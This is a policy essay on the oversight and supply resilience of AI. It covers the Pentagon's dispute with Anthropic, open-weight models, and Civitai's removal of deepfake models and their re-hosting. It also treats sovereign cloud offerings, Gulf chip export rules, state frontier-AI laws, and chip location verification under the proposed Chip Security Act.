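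Whether this was a failure of oversight depends on who should have oversight. Anthropic's supporters can say that a company knows best what its model can't do safely. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a vendor should have no veto. A legal ban on certain uses, binding every supplier and the department itself, would resolve the disagreement better than either side's contract terms, but Congress has not passed one.

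The Pentagon has since bought more models, adding Grok and ChatGPT in August to Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its staff portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Each supplier has its own model with its own faults, so one can fail without the others. The suppliers are less independent of the Pentagon than of one another. Hegseth ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, and any company that objects has seen what happened to Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

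That ruling conflicts with another. The government had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws, which sent the challenges to different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the first law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit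 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

The judges also disagreed about the danger. Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim of a hidden way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing certain military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both can be right about the technology, because Anthropic can't alter a copy it has delivered but could train its next model to refuse such work. Since every other developer could do the same, this risk is a better reason to keep two suppliers than to ban one.

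### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights can point to February 27, when the president posted a message on social media at 3:47 p.m. and federal employees began losing a tool they had used that morning. People who depend on a closed model can lose it because of a dispute they have no part in.

Open weights would not have helped those employees, because the order came from their own government, which could equally have told them to stop using an open model. They offer much more protection to people outside the United States. Suppose a hospital in Brazil runs an open model on servers it already owns. The hospital can carry on if the developer goes out of business, raises its prices or changes its terms, or if the American or Chinese government forbids the developer to serve Brazilians. The developer can't quietly replace the model with a worse one, and the hospital can keep patients'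 records on its own machines. No contract for a closed model protects a foreign customer as well, because a court or an export rule can override it.

Anyone can also host an open model, so a customer who doesn't own chips can choose among companies that run the same weights. Prompts and tests carry over when the customer switches hosts, which avoids most of the trouble the Pentagon had. But this redundancy doesn't protect against a hidden flaw in the weights, because every copy has it. No one can fix all the copies centrally, as a developer can with a model it hosts itself.

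Choosing open weights means a modest loss in quality. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed models the public can buy. They are further behind the best models overall, because the leading laboratories have better models that they have not released. A user can make up part of the difference by using more compute on each answer.

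A model that is some months old is usually good enough as a backup, but not for a user who needs the best model, as the US government apparently did with Mythos. A country that relies on Chinese open models still depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. Beijing could stop the next release, though it could not withdraw models already published.

The months before open models catch up also matter to regulators. If an authority restricts a dangerous ability in closed models, the restriction may work only until open models acquire the same ability. After that, it mainly affects people who would have obeyed it anyway.

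### Civitai's deleted models

The website Civitai is an example of a host trying to withdraw models that people can download. Its users share variants of open image generators, including small add-on files that let a generator draw a particular person. Many people used these files to make nonconsensual sexual images of women. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable variants intended to produce images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai.

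In May 2025 the model-hosting site Civitai banned models of real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Because Civitai hosted most of these models, the ban affected most of them at once. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

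But Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organized on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and moved them to Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models. One user wrote software to transfer the files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* counted more than 5,000 there, about a tenth of the number deleted.

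The archivists gave the files bland names such as "Test model", so a visitor to Hugging Face could not find them by searching for a celebrity. They then built a separate website where users could find each deleted model's new address by looking up its old name or its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy banned sexual content created without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* accused the company of not living up to its stated values, noting that some of its executives had called for an end to such pornography.

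The ban still had some effect. Nine-tenths of the deleted models did not turn up in 404 Media's count, and a casual user had to know about the archive to find the rest. Some of the missing models may be on other sites or private computers, so more than a tenth probably survived. The payment companies could press Civitai because it needed them to collect money, but they didn't impose the same rule on every host, so some of the deleted models reappeared on a site with a different policy.

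Civitai had a hash for every file it deleted, and these hashes helped the archivists. If Hugging Face had received the list, it could have blocked exact copies automatically. An uploader can defeat this by changing a single number in the file, but the people who moved thousands of files in bulk had not hidden them that carefully. 404 Media found the copies using the hashes and other details from the researchers' list.

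### What a recall can still reach

A developer withdraws a closed model by shutting off access to it, or by telling a few cloud companies to do so. A recall order to the developer works because the authority can identify every company that has a copy. With an open model, the authority can order the main hosts to delete their copies, but the weights send no signal showing where they are running, and nobody has a list of the people who downloaded them. Revoking the model's license would make further use illegal, but it wouldn't reveal who was still using the model.

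How much a partial recall achieves depends on the danger. Suppose 100,000 people use a model through five hosts and 1,000 others run their own copies. If all five hosts obey, and nobody they turn away finds a copy, the recall stops 99 percent of users. That would prevent most of the harm from fake sexual images, because that harm grows with the number of people making them. But if the danger is that one skilled person will use the model to help design a weapon, the 1,000 private copies matter far more than the 100,000 accounts.

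An authority can do most about services that reach many people, because these services need somewhere to list their files, a way to collect money and, to be easily available on phones, a place in Apple's or Google's app store. They also need computing power. A hobbyist can run a small image model on a home computer, but a popular chatbot needs a data center.

Suppliers of that computing power can apply pressure too. Civitai once let visitors generate images on its site through OctoML, a company that used Amazon's servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". After that investigation, both companies introduced new measures against abuse. The measures covered only images made through Civitai's service, and people who had downloaded the models could still use them at home.

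A service that app stores reject can run as a website, and one that loses card payments can accept cryptocurrency. Each workaround loses some customers, which may be enough for an authority that only wants to make a harmful service rare. Preventing all use of an open model would take a decision before its release, because afterward the authority would have to track down an unknown number of copies.

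## National AI infrastructure and who does the governing

The US government can order an American company to withdraw a model or close an account, but it has much less power over a host that answers to another state. Many governments now want their own hosts and are building sovereign stacks. According to Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), AI sovereignty is a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI infrastructure, so a state can pursue it without making everything at home.

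A sovereign stack can make the same work easier for one government to oversee and harder for another. Suppose a developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips. If an American cloud company runs the data center, the United States can order it to stop the run. If an Emirati company runs the data center, the Emirati government can give the order, and the United States can do little more than block sales of new chips to the company. A future international body would need the consent of whichever government controls the site.

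### The cut-offs behind the demand

European advocates of sovereign infrastructure often cite the case of Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. That May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it never suspended its services to the court itself. It is undisputed that Khan lost his account after an American order, but not who disconnected it.

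Microsoft has since changed its account. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of Parliament that the decision had been the International Criminal Court's, not Microsoft's, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that testimony and apologized for an "inaccuracy", according to The Register's summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. Its lawyers had meanwhile looked for a way to avoid a repeat. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* cites a German magazine's report that they now regard Microsoft as a mere technical platform, which leaves each customer to decide whether a sanctioned employee keeps an account. An American court might not accept that interpretation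 of Microsoft's role.

In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that is 49 percent owned by Russia's Rosneft and has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's services, and staff lost access to their official email and company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara called the suspension Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported, and asked the Delhi High Court to restore the service. The court issued a notice on a Monday and Microsoft restored the service that Wednesday, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said only that it was talking with the EU about continuity of service.

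Keeping Nayara's data in India would not have prevented this, because Microsoft, which controlled the accounts, also does business in Europe. It did help that Nayara could fall back on an Indian email provider, Rediff, and take Microsoft to an Indian court.

Unlike those cases, a cut-off in June 2026 involved AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a June 12 order barring every foreign national, in any country, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The order required a license for any foreign access, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls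 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of export controls. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

An overseer could count this as a success, since it took only one letter to withdraw a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. For a foreign ministry that had built its services on Fable, the withdrawal was the event a sovereign stack should guard against. Owning chips and a data center would not have helped the ministry unless it also had another model to use.

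### What the buyer of a sovereign cloud controls

Companies now sell AI products and services under the label of sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reviews such offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and some smaller firms. Buyers usually gain some control over where the computing happens and whose law applies to it, but seldom over the chips, the software or the most capable models. The table sets out the three types of sovereign cloud the report describes.

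| Type of cloud | Who runs it | What the buyer gains | What stays foreign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American company's cloud with added controls | The American company | Data stays in the country, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | The operator, its home law, the software and the chips |
| Cloud run by a local partner | A local company, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | Local staff, and a legal barrier against foreign requests for data | The software, from Google or Microsoft, and the chips |
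| Disconnected cloud | Vetted local staff in a secure building | It can run without a link to the supplier | The origin of the software and the chips |

The added controls in the first row protect customers against surveillance much better than against a loss of service. If a customer keeps its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft can't read the data, but it can still stop the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the American government could still issue such an order.

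A local partner offers more protection. The French defense group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, so an American order to close an account would have to go through a company subject to French law. Google might still have to stop supplying updates, leaving S3NS with the software it already had.

Nvidia sells national AI infrastructure as an "AI factory", a package of chips, networking, software and data center design that can be ready in as little as 90 days. As of June 2026, the HAI team had found such projects in 25 countries, often operated by the national telephone company. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Although the projects have many local operators, they all depend on Nvidia, which would be costly to replace.

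OpenAI sells access to its models, adapted to local languages and sometimes hosted in the customer's country, but customers can't inspect or retrain them. A supplier can also withdraw for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI has shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom, a project the British government had counted on for its own AI plans.

The report concludes that these products often rearrange dependence without removing it, even though HAI discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the report's four authors consults for Google. Its evidence is mostly companies' public announcements, so it is a better guide to what they offer than to how the contracts would hold up under a government order.

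### A European, a Gulf and a Chinese program

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, Stargate UAE and China's domestic chip program show how differently states can divide control of the layers. Their budgets measure different things. Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European cloud, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and European governments take part as customers. Benaich (2025), an investor, puts the United Arab Emirates' spending on Stargate UAE at $20 billion. China has put close to $100 billion into a state fund for its chip industry, according to the Center for a New American Security report *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025).

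| | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Stargate UAE | China's domestic stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | American designs, mostly from TSMC's factories | Nvidia's, from TSMC's factories | Huawei's and others', partly with foreign memory |
| Operator | Amazon's German subsidiaries | G42, an Emirati state-backed company, builds the site, mainly for OpenAI | Chinese companies |
| Models | The customer's choice | OpenAI's | Chinese companies' |
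| American conditions on chips | No license in practice, as of July 2026 | Unpublished security terms at first, then no license for approved buyers | Refusal by default for the strongest chips |
| Who could order a job to stop | Germany, the EU and, through Amazon, the United States | The UAE and, through OpenAI, the United States | China |

Staff who live in the EU run Amazon's European cloud, which is physically and logically separate from the rest of the company's network. A fault like the one that began in Virginia in October 2025 should therefore not spread to it. But Amazon still owns it, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives weaker legal protection than a cloud owned by a local partner.

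Europe's supply of advanced AI chips also depends on how the United States enforces its export rules. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these rules require a license to export such chips anywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China. Germany was not one of those countries, but BIS could presumably start enforcing the requirement there without a new law from Congress.

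In the UAE, the conditions have changed several times in little more than a year:

- **May 2025.** The two governments agreed that the UAE could buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year and would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American cloud companies would run most of the rest. Some American officials thought the security terms too vague, as The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports.
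- **November 2025.** The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips each, if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to do so. The first chips under the deal reached the UAE in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.
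- **July 2026.** BIS dropped the license requirement for UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Exporters must still check that the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule gave up much of the US control over the region's computing. The earlier limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers were conditions of the licenses, so they ended when the licenses did. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably closes part of that gap, since it applies worldwide.

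The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the two companies must become American or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, the UAE will have secured chips for G42, its national champion, by moving it under American law.

Data centers in the UAE also share a risk of failure because they are in the same country. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened the Stargate campus in a video, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July. The Just Security article estimates that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed it by six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10 percent, and brought annual insurance to 0.5 percent of the investment. A government that moves its computing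 from several foreign regions to its own territory may gain legal control but lose geographic spread.

China controls more of its stack than either of the others. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani rate 12 countries and blocs on their control over AI and their ability to keep it running through shocks. They call only the United States and China fully sovereign, rate the UAE as partially sovereign, and describe the EU as beginning to reduce its dependence. The rating overstates China's control over supply, because Huawei still relies on foreign memory and SMIC on imported machines. It is accurate about command, since Beijing can give orders to every Chinese company in the chain.

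### Choosing which dependence to accept

Few countries can follow China, so most have to decide where independence is worth paying for. To help with that decision, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, score technologies on three measures. Exposure is how much a country depends on a technology and how hard it would be to replace. Strategic importance is what the country would lose without it. Feasibility is whether the government can realistically change the situation. Where exposure and importance are both high, their recommendation depends on feasibility. They recommend "targeted intervention" at selected points if the government has practical tools, and "managed dependence" if it has few, which means making it easier to switch suppliers and setting apart the most sensitive uses.

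Sim and colleagues use cloud computing in the United Kingdom as their example of managed dependence. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 percent of the revenue. Even if they split 70 percent equally, the concentration index would be at least 2,450, against 1,410 for the world cloud market. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year, and Britain accounts for about 3 percent of world demand, too little to set terms alone. The domestic alternative, UKCloud, collapsed. Sim and colleagues therefore advise the government to write standards that let customers move their data and connect different clouds, and to pool its buying power with partners such as the EU, rather than back a national champion.

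Singapore's access to AI models is an example of where targeted intervention can work. Singapore can't afford to train frontier models, but it has more choice about which models it uses, because software such as OpenRouter lets customers switch between them and open models can't be withdrawn once released. The government can require such flexibility in what it buys. It can also adapt existing models, as the SEA-LION project did in building models for Southeast Asian languages from China's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

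Sim and colleagues rely on expert judgment and avoid numerical precision, which is reasonable for questions like these. But most of the British recommendation depends on one judgment, that a domestic cloud is infeasible. This judgment is convincing for a full rival to Amazon, but less convincing for a small cloud that could keep a few essential services running.

### Does managed dependence leave countries open to coercion?

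British members of Parliament pressed this objection at the February 2026 hearing, weeks after Trump had threatened tariffs on NATO allies over Greenland. Charlie Maynard told Milward that the US government has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else, and that Microsoft would obey in the end. Milward answered that cutting off an ally would damage one of America's largest exports. He added that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts, and that its Azure Local product can run some work while disconnected.

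Milward's commercial argument is persuasive about a lasting cut-off of a whole country but much weaker about a narrow one. Khan was one official and Nayara one company, and losing either as a customer cost Microsoft almost nothing. A government that wanted to put pressure on Britain could single out a regulator or a judge. Better standards for moving data would help such a target only if another provider were ready to take it on, and every large American provider would face the same order.

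Clayton and colleagues find that the first independent source removes the most leverage, so a modest alternative supplier might be worth more than its market share suggests. To survive, it would need the steady government customers that UKCloud lacked, and its backers should treat the extra cost as insurance. It would also have to be ready, with copies of the data in place, before a dispute begins.

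A country can have a chokepoint in the AI supply chain without fully controlling it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, but Sim and colleagues point out that American policy has at times shaped Dutch decisions on sales of the company's chipmaking machines. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defense, so it can't easily use ASML as leverage against Washington.

### Do separate stacks prevent common safety rules?

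The opposite worry is that national stacks will succeed. If many states have large data centers under their own law, a safety rule for the biggest training runs needs all of them to agree. By the arithmetic used earlier for cloud companies, if ten states each complied 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten would comply together only about 60 percent of the time. Each state would also have a reason to attract developers that others had turned away.

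Egan argues that the United States should supply its partners generously, because the country that provides most of the world's computing will have the most influence over the rules for its use. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and help other countries get useful applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarizes a June 2026 workshop whose participants thought the American lead gave Washington a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads.

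Leaving control with the United States would preserve a common point of control, but it would not guarantee a common safety rule. The UAE agreement tied chips to investment in the United States, and the July rule removed security conditions with no visible Emirati concession in return, according to Just Security. A government that accepts American control for safety reasons cannot be sure that Washington will use it to promote safety.

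National control can also help an international agreement. A state can promise to inspect data centers on its own soil and stop forbidden work in them, but it can promise much less about a foreign company's servers abroad. States that control their own sites could carry out agreed limits, but it would be difficult to get them to agree and to trust one another's inspections.

### A national stack on imported chips

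Whether national AI stacks fail independently depends on the layer. If a local company runs a data center with its own copy of a model, an outage at Amazon or an order to Anthropic will not stop it. If it rents a closed American model, as the Stargate UAE plan does with OpenAI's, it can still lose access in a day. A ban on new chips would do damage more slowly, but it would stop expansion in every country that buys from the same few designers. A serious flaw in Nvidia's software could affect all 25 of its AI factory countries at once. National stacks can therefore back one another up when an operator makes a mistake, but they offer little protection against trouble at Nvidia or TSMC.

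Before delivery, buyers of American chips must meet whatever conditions Washington enforces, which differ between Germany, the UAE and China. After delivery, the host state makes most of the rules, and no common safety requirement applies to all buyers. Supply conditions can affect an existing site only if its owner wants more chips or an American company runs it.

Refusing the next shipment of chips may come too late for some kinds of oversight. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorized for G42 in November 2025 would fill a 100-megawatt data center, by Just Security's estimate, and a site of that size could train a model above the EU's compute threshold in days. Refusing more chips would limit how many such models the owner could train, but only the host state, or an operator willing to refuse to train it, could prevent the first one.

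## Designs meant to keep several suppliers and one set of rules

In the best of the four cases in the worked example, suppliers fail independently but all follow the same rules. Legislators, engineers and AI companies have proposed or built several arrangements that could bring AI closer to that case. Most of them add a central part, such as a register or a set of keys, which can also fail. If its failure only stops reports from reaching a regulator, users still have the protection of several suppliers, but if chips need its authorization to run, its failure stops every supplier at once.

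| Design | Whom it binds | If the central part fails | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One register of large cloud customers | Every cloud company in the territory | Computing continues, unreported | In use for banks' suppliers in the EU, only proposed for AI |
| Duties on the developer | Large developers, wherever they compute | There is no central part | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
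| Location checks on chips | Exporters and foreign owners of American-designed chips | Computing continues, locations unknown | Nvidia has begun; a legal requirement is before Congress |
| Operating licenses that several keyholders sign | Every chip built to need a license | Chips stop when their licenses expire | Proposed, with no prototype |
| One halt order for all sites | One developer's own jobs | Jobs stop by mistake, or cannot be stopped | In use at OpenAI |

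### One register for all cloud companies

A developer that spreads its work over three clouds can stay below a reporting threshold at each, so somebody has to add up its use across all three. No government does this for AI, but the European Union does something close to it for banks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms, many of which depend on the same few technology suppliers. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with its technology suppliers and submit it to its supervisor. The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets combine the registers to see how many firms would be disrupted if one supplier failed. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

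One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand documents and inspect the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue, that is about $2.7 million a day. The authority can only recommend changes to the supplier's security, but if the supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. DORA also makes banks plan how they would leave a supplier, so the same law encourages both redundancy and oversight. The oversight of critical suppliers is only a year old, so it is too early to know how well it would work against a supplier determined to resist.

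In an AI version, developers would take the place of banks. Each developer would list the clouds it uses, each cloud company would list its large customers, and a regulator would compare the lists. A developer could then hide a computing job only if the cloud company helped. The only usage data the reports would need is chip-hours.

Cloud companies could be required to report any customer that used more than 10^23 operations, which is 1 percent of the EU's threshold for AI models and about 94,000 hours on one H100 at 30 percent efficiency. To hide 10^25 operations, a developer would then need more than a hundred accounts under different names, so the rule would work only if cloud companies also checked who owned each customer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to oversee AI through its hardware and considers identity checks straightforward for a single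 provider but hard to coordinate across several.

The clouds would fail as independently as before, since sending reports to the same office does not connect their machines. But a rule requiring every company to install the same monitoring program would create a risk of shared failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of them at airlines, banks and hospitals. A rule that specified what the reports must contain and let each company choose its own software would avoid that risk.

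A thief who copied the register would learn how much computing every large developer was buying. A false entry could also do more damage than one company's mistake, because every cloud provider might refuse the same innocent customer. People on the register would need a quick way to correct false entries.

Nvidia already collects part of such a register for its own purposes. It now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has not published the terms. Many neoclouds compete for customers who also buy from Nvidia directly, so they have to trust Nvidia not to use the lists against them. A public register would need legal protection against the same misuse.

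Neither register covers a developer's own data centers. A public one would also miss clouds in countries that did not take part.

### Duties that follow the developer

A law can avoid the problem of adding up cloud bills by placing the duty on the developer, as the EU's AI Act does. Three American states have now passed such laws.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties for large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
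| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

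California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the count includes later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require independent audits of these companies.

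The laws do not make a developer's cloud providers more likely to fail together. They also come close to a common national rule, because a company operating in all three states will probably find it easiest to meet the strictest deadline everywhere. Congress could still replace them with a weaker or stronger national law.

These laws are weak because the state learns mostly what the developer tells it. Whistleblowers and auditors can expose a false report, but whistleblowers must be willing to take the risk, and Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. A cloud company's bill would be better evidence of how much computing a developer had used, because the developer does not write it. Combining these laws with the shared register would make both stronger.

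California's law also gives the state no power to halt a training run. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than it costs to leave a gigawatt of servers idle for two hours. Developers that care about their reputation will report an incident anyway, but the fine alone would not be enough to make a reckless one do so. A foreign laboratory with no offices or customers in these states could ignore the laws, and a well-funded startup with little revenue would face only the lighter duties.

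### Measuring where a chip is

A developer outside the reach of these laws still needs chips, so some proposals attach the check to the chip. The simplest is a registry that lists each AI chip by a unique number, along with its owner and site. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or better in 2023, which makes it practical to record chips at the factory. But a record goes out of date when someone resells the chip, so a regulator also needs a way to locate it.

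GPS does not work well here. Its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Location verification by signal delay uses the speed of light instead:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
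3. The landmark checks the signature, to be sure which chip answered, and notes how much time has passed.
4. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a reply from it 4 milliseconds after sending a query. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the chip must be within 600 kilometers. It cannot be in China, because the island province of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometers away and a reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds.

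A slow answer proves much less, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add delay. A chip that hasn't been smuggled can therefore look farther away than it is. A smuggler can't make a distant chip look close by relaying its signals, because the relay adds time. But the smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and give it to an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer in the chip's place. Disconnecting the chip from the internet also prevents a measurement, though a chip that stops answering gives an inspector a reason to visit.

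Location checks on AI chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance changes a signal's round-trip time by only a fifth of a millisecond. The checks can tell Malaysia from China, but they cannot show that a chip has moved to another company across town. They also cannot identify who is using a chip over the internet, so a chip in the right building passes even if it is rented to a customer who should not have access to it.

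The cost of verifying chip locations is disputed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari, citing the same study, says that several dozen landmarks would be enough. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and concludes that the checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

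CSET recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections. Signal checks cost less as the number of chips grows, while an inspector can find out why a particular chip failed. If a million chips were monitored and one in a thousand answered slowly or not at all each week for an innocent reason, investigators would have a thousand false leads a week. They would have to look for patterns, such as a whole building going silent.

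CSET also recommends that one organization stay responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. An independent organization certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. If chip designers ran them instead, they would be reporting on their own customers and may lose sales when they find smugglers.

### The Chip Security Act

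Congress may soon require these checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Faisal reported on December 4 that it is one of the three chip bills bound for the annual defense bill, whose final text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text is likely to become law.

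The details may still change. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the act for the House defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-center AI chip above the export-control limits that goes abroad. It names three kinds:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically visits the approved site and counts the chips.
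- **Attestations.** An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically certifies that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must keep continuous control of them, including repairs and disposal.
- **Pings.** A landmark server measures the signal delay, as described above.

A fourth clause allows any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country. Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies. An American hyperscaler that runs its own data centers abroad could probably satisfy the rule with attestations, while a new chip-rental company in Southeast Asia might have to accept pings. An audit requires Commerce to trust the inspector, an attestation requires it to trust the company that runs the site, and a ping requires it to trust the landmark's operator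 and the secrecy of the chip's key.

None of the methods would make suppliers fail together. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or other shutdown device, or any physical change to the hardware. If every landmark server broke, the chips would keep working, but Commerce would not know where they were until someone fixed the servers.

The bill has several gaps. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the inspections are "periodic", which may give a site time to bring back missing chips, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. The deadline for the basic checks has grown from 180 days to a year, and improved checks might not be required until about four years after the act passes. The registry of chips and users is optional. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but anyone can confirm these points from the bill's text.

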